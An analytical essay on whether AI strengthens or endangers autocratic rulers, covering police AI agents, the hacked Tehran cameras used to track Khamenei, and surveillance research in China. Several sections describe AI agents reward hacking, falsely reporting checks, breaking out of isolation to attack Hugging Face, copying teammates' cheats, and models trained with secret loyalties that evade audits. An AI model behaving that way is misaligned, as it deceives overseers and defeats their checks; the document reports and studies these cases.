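AI could reduce the number of engineers further, because AI agents can now write and maintain large programs. If each engineer has a 1 percent chance of betraying the ruler in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent with 50 engineers and 5 percent with five. But each of the five would have more power and be harder to replace. An agent could also review every change and report any unauthorised ones, as long as the engineer who made the change can't edit the agent's instructions.

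A ministry that rented such agents would depend on the company that supplied them. Running a downloaded copy would prevent the company from suddenly cutting off access, but the ministry would still have to trust that nobody had trained the model to serve someone else.

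## AI agents that depart from their orders

A ruler who distrusts his officers and engineers may want to give their work to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents have no relatives in the crowd and no grievances about pay. But an agent may meet the measure officials use to judge it without achieving what they wanted, falsely report success, or serve someone who has secretly altered it.

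Rulers have always needed and feared the security services that keep them in power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of their AI systems, argues that AI gives the state more capacity but makes its leader dependent on the agents and the companies that provide them. The evidence that agents depart from their orders comes from AI companies' own systems and from experiments, mostly on programming and computer security. None of it comes from police use.

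### Closing cases without checking them

Suppose the ministry in the invented province gives an AI agent its 10,098 alerts, 99 of which concern real organisers. For each alert, the agent should compare travel records, read messages, and either close the case as harmless or pass it to the police. Its developers trained it with a reward for every case it closed.

A careful agent closes 97 percent of the harmless cases and forwards those of 90 of the 99 organisers. Another agent has learned that it gets the same reward faster without opening the records, so it closes every case.

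| | Agent that checks | Agent that doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 9,708 | 10,098 |
| Correct decisions | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Organisers passed to the police | 90 | 0 |

The second agent closes more cases and is right more often, because almost everyone on the list is harmless. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. If the agent also reports that it compared the travel records, those reports are false.

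Spot checks may not reveal the problem. If an official rechecks 50 of the second agent's closed cases at random, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them concerns an organiser. Adding 20 invented organisers to the queue would be a better test. If neither agent could tell the invented cases from real ones, the careful agent would pass on about 18 and the second agent none.

Rewarding an agent for each organiser it finds can create a different problem, because the agent then has a reason to make harmless people look guilty. Officials in Xinjiang similarly accused drunkards of extremism to fill their quotas. Human officers also cheat on their targets, but one who skips his visits affects only his own district, while an agent that skips its checks leaves unchecked files in every town that uses it.

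Clearer instructions may not stop AI agents from departing from their orders. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes reward hacking in its tests in *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). The systems cheated even though they were aware that this went against what users wanted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

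The agents seem to have attacked another company mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. They had quickly found a way to produce the required data without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they wanted to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included one.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Of the 533 already in contact when it began, more than 90 percent soon took part. They reasoned that it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

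A ruler would be alarmed to find that level of organisation in his police. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise to cheat on a measure, but it doesn't show that these agents wanted power or had turned against OpenAI.

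The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, so they may have missed things. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the main model was an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release. A ministry would be more likely to use a finished product. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

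### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

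Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, while 4 percent cheated when the record contained only honest work.

Those figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The next table shows how often three models cheated in a later experiment, depending on how many accepted cheats were in the record.

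| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44 percent cheating rate when no cheat was in view probably reflects what the agents had heard about grading. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that the system accepted any code that passed the tests, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this.

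Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A ministry could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing the right model, if it could get it. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model that behaves well on one task may not on another.

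Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a warning cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

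The cheating did not always persist. When a new agent started a new problem with only the previous agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the previous agent had seen a cheat accepted, and 32 percent if it had not. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Regularly replacing agents and clearing their shared records might therefore limit cheating.

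The agents in Vaid's experiments, and many of those in the Hugging Face attack, had tasks they could not complete honestly. Police software assigns such tasks too. IJOP sent officers in Xinjiang to investigate people who turned out to be dead. If an agent closed a case like that by inventing an interview and the system accepted it, other agents might start inventing interviews with living people. But Vaid tested only programming problems, so nobody knows how often this would happen in police work.

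### Harari's warning to autocrats

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI could take control of a ruler who depends on it. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates overthrew, assassinated or manipulated dozens of them. He says AI would be a subordinate far more powerful than the dictator and beyond the dictator's control. He adds that a paranoid ruler would be very easy to manipulate.

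Harari thinks democracies are harder for an AI to capture than dictatorships. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media, whereas in a highly centralised state it would have to manipulate only one person.

His argument assumes that the AI's behaviour serves some end other than the ruler's, that it can persuade the ruler, and that the ruler can't independently check what it tells him. This could happen even if the AI doesn't seek power. Suppose a system chooses which five of 10,000 daily reports the ruler sees, and learns from his reactions. If he responds most to reports that make his generals look disloyal, it will send him more of them. He might dismiss his best commanders even though every report was true.

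This kind of capture is more plausible than a machine plotting to seize power. Vaid cites earlier research showing that language models tend to agree with their users' views. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a similarly gradual loss of control, in which officials keep signing decisions but machines determine their options. It says this is probably more likely than a coup.

The historical evidence supports only part of Harari's case. Ambitious subordinates have brought down many autocrats, but they had allies and often soldiers, and an AI system that writes briefings has neither. There is no documented case of an AI system gaining control over a ruler. A ruler can also keep rival agencies and compare their accounts, although this protects him less if they all use the same AI model.

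### Hidden loyalties and coups

A human plotter could also use AI against the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI systems with secret loyalties could help a small group carry out a coup. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has intentionally made to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing that it does so. A disloyal engineer or a foreign government could give a model such a loyalty. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* adds that the attacker could be another AI system.

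Recruiting people for a coup is dangerous because any of them may talk. Suppose a plotter needs 200 police officers, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting him. The chance that at least one reports him is 98 percent. If an automated force did the officers' work and he needed only five engineers to alter it, the chance would fall to about 10 percent.

The example assumes that the alteration works and that nobody finds it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. One is that the plotter can make the model loyal in the way he intends, and he may fail if the model doesn't understand his goal well enough.

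The agents would also need to control something that matters in a coup, such as patrol orders, locks or armed drones. Most political policing still uses AI only to sort leads for officers. A secretly loyal model in that role could keep a plotter's name off a list, but it couldn't deploy armed men.

Some evidence suggests that people can build hidden loyalties into AI models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to covertly favour one politician. Tests of the models' behaviour mostly missed the loyalty, but checks of the training data caught it. A ministry that buys a finished model may never see its training data.

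*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) also reports that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a released model can give one person's views special weight, but it doesn't establish a secret loyalty under Forethought's definition, because a model might pick up such a habit without anyone intending it. Neither finding involves a model that has helped with a coup.

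### Why a ruler might still prefer agents

The opposite danger is an automated force that obeys a dictator completely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could use drones and robots as police and soldiers to suppress uprisings that human forces might refuse to put down. It also warns that insiders or hackers could take over such a force.

Before giving an agent any authority, a ministry can test the model behind it in thousands of simulated riots and bribery attempts, which it can't do with a colonel. If the agent does well, the ministry can copy it to every town, and if a later version misbehaves, it can restore the old one. Replacing a colonel is riskier because he may join the opposition, and his friends may resent how the ruler treated him.

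*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that agents' lack of human feelings also creates a problem for the regime, because agents don't fear prison or feel loyalty to the nation or the Party. Its conclusion that efforts to motivate them are futile goes too far. Developers can change how an agent behaves by retraining it, and in Vaid's experiments a plain written warning prevented most of the cheating if it came early enough.

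The stronger argument for using AI agents is that they can be tested, but the tests have to resemble the real work. Most of the cheating by Vaid's agents appeared once they could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, so an official who tested the agents only one at a time would have missed it.

In routine work such as checking alerts, a ministry can correct an agent's mistakes as it finds them. During a coup, it may not get a chance to correct them, and even an agent that passed every test could fail in a situation nobody thought to test. A ruler can limit the danger by keeping agents away from weapons and his own guard, but he then still depends on officers for his personal safety.

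## Surveillance networks used against the state that built them

A ruler who keeps AI agents away from his bodyguards may still have street cameras that record where those guards park. Anyone who hacks the cameras he bought to monitor the public can use them to watch him. On 28 February 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in central Tehran. People familiar with the operation told reporters that hacked traffic cameras had helped Israel plan the strike.

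### What an intruder gets from pooled data

In 1971 eight activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents in suitcases. The papers exposed the FBI's spying on dissidents, but they came only from one small office's files, and staff soon noticed the theft.

A hacker who copies a police database leaves the original in place, so the police may not notice for years. He may also get far more from one breach, because modern platforms combine records. Data stolen from Xinjiang's IJOP, for example, would already be sorted by identity number.

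Until recently, the volume of video gave the state some protection. A thousand cameras record 24,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all at normal speed, one feed at a time, would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a Financial Times report, describes software that lets users search video in ordinary words, for example for a car that has passed the same spot several times. Iran had hacked cameras in Israel too, but got limited use from them because it couldn't process the stream of images.

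Some cameras also transmit an analysis of what they see. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, found more than 150 licence-plate readers openly transmitting the plate, make and model of passing cars. Other cameras transmit digital representations of faces, which an intruder in a system built to identify dissidents could use to identify officials.

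Even if a ministry deletes its minister's records from a surveillance database, an attacker with access to the database may be able to infer where he is from his guards' cars. Suppose he is in his office one morning in ten, and a particular guard's car is outside on 90 percent of those mornings and 20 percent of others. Seeing that car raises the chance that the minister is there from 10 to 33 percent. Seeing three such cars raises it to 91 percent if the guards come and go independently. Guards on the same shift do not, so an attacker would want another kind of evidence.

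### How Israel tracked Khamenei

The Financial Times published the first detailed account within days, and The Irish Times also ran it as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending encrypted images to servers in Israel. One camera showed where the guards of senior officials parked near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his offices. Algorithms helped build files on the guards' addresses, hours, routes to work and the people they usually protected.

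An intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation later told the Associated Press (AP) much the same, according to its investigation in SecurityWeek, *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*. This makes the account more credible, although AP's two sources may overlap with those of the Financial Times.

The cameras were one of hundreds of intelligence streams. Israel had also penetrated Iran's mobile networks, and the CIA had a human source, whose information the Financial Times called more concrete than the signals intelligence. On the day of the strike, Israel disrupted parts of about a dozen phone masts near Pasteur Street so that the guards' phones would seem busy to anyone calling to warn them. Israeli jets then fired as many as 30 precision munitions at the compound.

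In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, unnamed Israeli officials said Israel had also recruited insiders and broken into payment systems and the databases of Iran's police and military. Some of those databases listed where leaders would shelter during an attack or uprising. A classified AI platform searched the combined material. The officials said Israel had been monitoring meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the past year.

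Far less is on the record.

| Named official | What he said | Did he mention cameras? |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Caine, chair of the US joint chiefs of staff | US cyberattacks hampered Iran's ability to see and communicate, and a "trigger event" led to a daylight strike | Not in the reported remarks |
| Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister | Israel had intelligence about the leaders' meetings, and a security gap probably remained | Not in the reported remarks |
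| Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of the Iranian parliament's security committee | Israel controlled "all the cameras at our intersections" | Yes, but five months before the strike |
| Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's FSB | Software backdoors in Tehran's cameras helped locate the victims | Yes, but Russia had no part in the operation |

Araghchi's admission, reported in The Irish Times' *'Everything was wrecked'* (2026), is the strongest of these, because he was in the compound during the strike and had no obvious reason to exaggerate Israel's knowledge. Bortnikov, by contrast, had a message to promote, as he used the case to warn other governments against relying on Western technology, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Warns Smart Cameras Could Expose Leaders' Locations*.

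The anonymous accounts also disagree about the timing. Berman (2026), in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, cites a New York Times report that the allies delayed a planned Friday night attack to strike during the Saturday meeting. One of AP's sources said the allies brought the operation forward, while the Israeli officials said the meeting had moved from Saturday evening to that morning.

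The cameras probably helped Israel learn the guards' routines and confirm who was arriving. There is no good evidence that the strike would have failed without them. Khamenei had two bunkers that Israeli bombs couldn't reach, but he stayed above ground while American forces massed nearby. That decision still amazed Israeli officials a month later.

### Warnings before the strike

Iran had several years' notice that its cameras were insecure. In 2021 an exile group leaked footage of abuses inside Tehran's Evin prison. In 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and it posted gigabytes of footage and internal data online. During the June 2025 war, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used Tehran's cameras to locate and bomb a meeting of the national security council, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian. Nabavian gave his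 public warning that September.

As a precaution, officials restricted guards' use of mobile phones. This set Israeli intelligence back for a while, but the guards checked their phones when their shifts ended. The cameras were harder to secure because sanctions made it difficult to buy up-to-date equipment and pirated copies of Windows were common.

The Iranian government also needed more cameras to control its own people, and it installed new ones during the protests of December 2025, a person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times. According to a regional official, Israel hacked the feeds from these cameras in real time and learned who belonged to the Basij, the paramilitary force that helps suppress protests. In March, Israel reportedly combined footage from traffic cameras, dashboard cameras and drones with car registrations to identify Basij checkpoints, even though many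 members had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets.

Iran's system for internet blackouts created a similar weakness, because Iranian officials' messages passed through the same central points the system used to cut off the public. Israeli officials listed these points among the systems they had penetrated.

### Stolen police files in Belarus and Xinjiang

Domestic opponents can steal a state's surveillance records and publish them. In summer 2021 the Cyber Partisans, hackers opposed to the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, announced that they had broken into the interior ministry's systems. They obtained passport records, logs of emergency calls, lists of alleged informants and recordings of tapped phone calls. Former police officers worked with the group. The head of the Belarusian KGB acknowledged on state television that hackers had attacked personal data and blamed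 foreign intelligence services.

The stolen records helped activists and journalists identify officers and officials. They also harmed Russia, an ally of Belarus, when the investigative group Bellingcat used Belarusian border records from the hackers to help identify a Russian military intelligence officer who had lived in Italy as a jewellery designer. But Lukashenko stayed in power, and his police still had their data and kept tracking down protesters. Fear of exposure may have made some officers or informants more cautious, though nobody has measured this.

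The Xinjiang Police Files came from police computers in two counties. An anonymous hacker copied and decrypted them, and the researcher Adrian Zenz and a group of news organisations published them in May 2022. They included more than 5,000 police photographs, over 2,800 of which showed detainees, and instructions to shoot people who tried to escape from the camps. For some relatives abroad, the photographs were the first proof in years of what had happened to a family member.

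The files had some diplomatic effect. Germany's foreign minister called for an investigation, and days later the German government refused investment guarantees to a company, reportedly Volkswagen, over human rights in Xinjiang. But that October, the United Nations Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against even debating the region. The leak made the government's denials less credible, but there is no sign that it led to releases or stopped the police from working.

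### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Breaking into a well-defended network used to take a skilled team. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the network had been through a security design review and contained no planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

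The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A ministry with alert defenders would be a harder target, and the public version might refuse to help a dissident. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also suggests that the models' abilities are still limited. On tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category.

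Defenders can use AI to find the same weaknesses first. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers and cameras, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. Each fix protects the organisations that install it, but it also gives attackers a clue about how to break into those that don't.

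*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes an NCSC official who thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely. When Martin wrote it in September, suppliers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses involved was new. Attackers were using cheap, capable open models, which a small opposition group could also download.

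Who gains therefore depends heavily on how quickly an organisation updates its equipment. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours. But Iranian-linked hackers targeting cameras in Israel and the Gulf states in 2026 tried some flaws that owners could have fixed since 2017, according to ASIS International's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says*. A rich ministry with new equipment and good engineers could become safer as AI finds its flaws, but a city with tens of thousands of ageing cameras from many suppliers will probably become easier to hack, at least for the next few years.

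### What isolation and updates can do

Taking cameras off the public internet removes many of the easiest ways in. Suppose the police in the invented province have 10,000 cameras exposed to the internet, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a weakness an intruder can use. At least one camera almost certainly has such a weakness. If the police put all the cameras behind 100 guarded connections, each with the same odds, the chance that at least one connection has a weakness falls to about 10 percent.

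The calculation assumes that weaknesses occur independently, but cameras that run the same software can share a flaw that gives an attacker access to all of them at once. In 2019 the security engineer Paul Marrapese found serious flaws in millions of cameras and similar devices sold under dozens of brand names. The flaws were so widespread because a few manufacturers had used the same software.

A closed network can also have weak security inside. Brown says that designers of such networks often assume no intruder will get in, and so don't require passwords on the cameras. A disloyal employee can let an intruder in, and so can a supplier who tampers with equipment before delivery. The police would need passwords inside the network and someone checking what leaves it. If each camera produces two megabits a second, copying a thousand feeds abroad means sending about 22 terabytes a day, which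 a competent person checking the traffic should notice. An intruder who takes only licence plates or face data would be much harder to spot.

Splitting the data would limit the damage further. If 30 provinces keep separate databases with separate passwords, a single break-in exposes only one province's data, though suspects who cross a provincial border become harder to follow.

Protecting a surveillance network from hackers can also mean switching parts of it off. After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services switched off parts of a special system protecting Vladimir Putin and his closest aides until engineers had tried to seal it off from the internet, according to two people familiar with the matter. A Ukrainian hacker said that other cameras in Moscow, including some around the Kremlin, were still being hacked regularly.

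### Why a regime can survive a break-in

Iran's government kept governing after losing its leader, Khamenei, and many of his senior officials in one morning. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Israel says it killed more than 250 other senior officials in the following weeks, but more militant subordinates often took their places. After a month of bombing, Israeli officials called the regime battered but resilient. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, judged that Tehran had survived unprecedented military, economic and political pressure between January and June.

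Leaders can also hide from very good surveillance. Israel and its allies spent more than a year looking for Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader behind the October 2023 attack, and used software to search crowds for people who walked like him. Israeli soldiers killed him in what the army called a chance encounter. A drone had filmed him first, but his goggles and scarf kept him from being recognised.

But hiding makes it harder to govern. Mojtaba Khamenei has been largely isolated for his own protection, and Araghchi said in an interview published in July that he had not yet met him. Araghchi had stayed alive by constantly driving around Tehran. A ruler in hiding might want fewer cameras on the streets he uses, but those may be the same streets where his police most need to see a crowd forming.

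## Which older causes of failure AI would remove

Rulers' older methods failed too, which is why they keep buying cameras that an enemy might hack. AI helps a lot with some of the old problems, such as files that nobody had time to read, but it does much less about a failing economy or a rival in the leadership.

### Watchers, informants, files and officers

Surveillance by human agents is expensive. The Stasi more than doubled its full-time staff between 1970 and 1989, but could still follow only a small part of the population closely. Once a camera network is in place, adding a name to the watchlist costs almost nothing. AI reduces the expense of surveillance but doesn't remove it, because the state still has to pay for the equipment and for officers to answer the alerts.

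Informants often lied or withheld information. Yevno Azef, a paid informer for the tsar's secret police, led the group that assassinated Russia's interior minister in 1904. A ruler with cameras and intercepts depends less on informants, and he can also use software to watch his own staff. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on China's grid workers, who monitor households and settle disputes. Cities track these workers by GPS and make them upload live photographs to show they are on patrol. Zhang's team used 51,611 procurement contracts and found a statistically significant fall in protests in cities that monitored grid workers digitally.

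AI probably does more to stop staff from skipping visits than from making up the answers they record. GPS can show that a worker stood outside a flat, but not that he asked the right questions. Officers in Xinjiang sometimes entered made-up answers even though an app tracked them.

AI comes closest to removing the problem of reports that nobody reads in time. On 10 September 2001 the US National Security Agency intercepted two messages hinting at an event the next day, but it did not translate them until 12 September. A language model could have translated them in seconds. In her interview with Truex, Jennifer Pan points out that AI also generates far more text, so sorting through it may not get easier. That is a bigger problem on public platforms than in private messages, where there is less reason to send machine-written text in bulk.

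Of the older causes of failure, AI has done least to remove the risk that officers will refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Software can now delete a post or lock a ticket gate without an officer's involvement, but governments still need armed officers to storm a building.

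### Face recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a ruler comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which has the same title as the later study of censorship software. The 2023 paper combines news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 police and security contracts with face-recognition companies.

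Police buy more face recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The places with the most AI might therefore also have the most protests even if the AI worked, so a simple comparison of places with more and less of it would be misleading.

To get around this, the researchers used the weather, which the police can't influence. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. They then tested whether protest-prone weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI:

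unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

Here *b* is the effect of protest-prone weather where police have an average amount of AI, and *c* is the change in that effect for each extra standard deviation of AI. The estimates were about 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*, so one extra standard deviation of AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone had no such effect.

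AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments. But nobody assigned police AI at random, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from roughly no reduction to a reduction of about half.

Local officials might also have suppressed news of unrest where they bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally don't block news of local unrest and that the results were similar for more and less sensitive events.

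A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, supports the main finding with different data. Its researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable citywide effect. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protests within 200 metres, but some protests may have moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away.

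These city-level results are correlations, but both studies suggest that the ability to identify people matters more than visible cameras. Neither shows that AI could stop a revolution. Only about a quarter of the episodes Beraja and colleagues counted were protests, and the rest were demands or threats. They also caution that their findings don't mean China owes its stability mainly to AI.

### Fewer benefits and more arrests

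A government that can't tell its determined opponents from people with milder complaints may try to keep everyone content with welfare and public services. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that digital surveillance makes it easier to find and arrest the determined ones.

Xu tested this in about 3,000 Chinese counties using the Golden Shield, a police project that linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Places completed it at different times, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how much more an outcome changed in places that had finished than in places that hadn't. This cancels out permanent differences between counties. Local security spending rose 11.6 percent more where the first phase was complete. A more conservative method that accounted for the previous year's spending gave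 3.6 percent.

Counties that piloted the camera phase recorded about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so the number almost doubled. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that officials may have already arrested most dissidents or that people may have learned to hide, but the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Cheaper surveillance therefore didn't reduce spending on local police. Counties made up for the extra security spending by increasing their spending on welfare, education and farming more slowly, and this shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending. The results are about digital surveillance rather than AI specifically, since the first phase was complete by 2005.

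Surveillance also affects people who never meet the police. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that digital surveillance makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying. If they are right, a ruler can't count on fear of a new system to last.

### Causes that AI hardly touches

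East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history and still faced problems that the Stasi couldn't solve. In October 1989 its chief economic planner warned the leadership that just halting the growth of foreign debt would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 percent. That month Erich Honecker's colleagues forced him out as leader. The Soviet troops stationed in the country stayed in their barracks while the protests grew.

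AI might help an economy grow, but using it for surveillance doesn't pay debts. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects AI to reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police, but thinks people will remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when official blunders cause economic distress. If a regime has spent less on welfare because it can arrest its opponents, its citizens may also be angrier when a slump comes.

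Splits among leaders bring down more dictators than street protests do. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Surveillance could help a ruler catch plotting ministers, but the official who runs it could also plot and would know whom the ruler suspects.

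AI can't replace a foreign protector's army or loans either. It may even make a small state more dependent on foreigners. Pan notes that Chinese or American suppliers could cut off a government that uses their models.

### Human limits on cruelty

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI could remove the restraint that stopped the Alpha unit. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, he writes, and "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be." He argues that an AI-enabled autocracy would not have those limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that worry him: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, years of personalised propaganda, and AI advice on strategy.

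Truex put this argument to Pan and Molly Roberts, who both study Chinese censorship. Pan said that no new technology is bound to favour governments or citizens. Social media, which early admirers called "liberation technology", helped people coordinate but didn't bring democracy. Roberts expects AI to help both governments and citizens too. It could spare a government from relying on people whose interests differ from its own. It could also do some of the work of the civic groups that China has suppressed, such as searching millions of official documents for evidence of corruption, without activists having to meet.

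Roberts and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Roberts accepts that AI can replace unreliable human watchers, and Amodei is describing AI more powerful than any that Pan and Roberts have been able to study. The remaining disagreement is over whether citizens can keep adapting once machines also do the enforcing. An activist can use a model on her laptop to expose a corrupt official, but not to protect herself from an armed drone.

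So far the measured effects favour rulers, at least in China. Pan and Roberts are right that this wasn't certain beforehand, and China may be a poor guide to other countries. In an interview with The Diplomat, Minxin Pei said that governments importing Chinese equipment would see "a real and substantial improvement" in their surveillance, though these governments lack the Communist Party's organisation. Amodei's warning applies to a regime mainly to the extent that machines can carry out its physical enforcement.

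### What still needs people

Much of the work of control is physical, such as searching homes, making arrests, guarding prisoners and breaking up crowds. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* lists jobs in China's grid system, including patrolling neighbourhoods, supervising people who have protested or left prison, and monitoring whether residents follow the official ideology.

Suppose software in the invented province identifies all 50,000 people at a march. If the province has 4,000 officers and each arrest takes two of them four hours, they can make 4,000 arrests in an eight-hour shift. Arresting everyone would occupy the whole force for nearly two weeks. The police could arrest 200 organisers in an afternoon, so identification helps a lot before a crowd gathers. Once it has gathered, the police may have to frighten people into going home.

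Iran faced this problem in January 2026, when protests over its collapsing currency had spread to at least 46 cities, according to UN News (2026). Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Iran's street cameras, phone monitoring and face recognition did not stop millions of people from joining protests across all 31 provinces.

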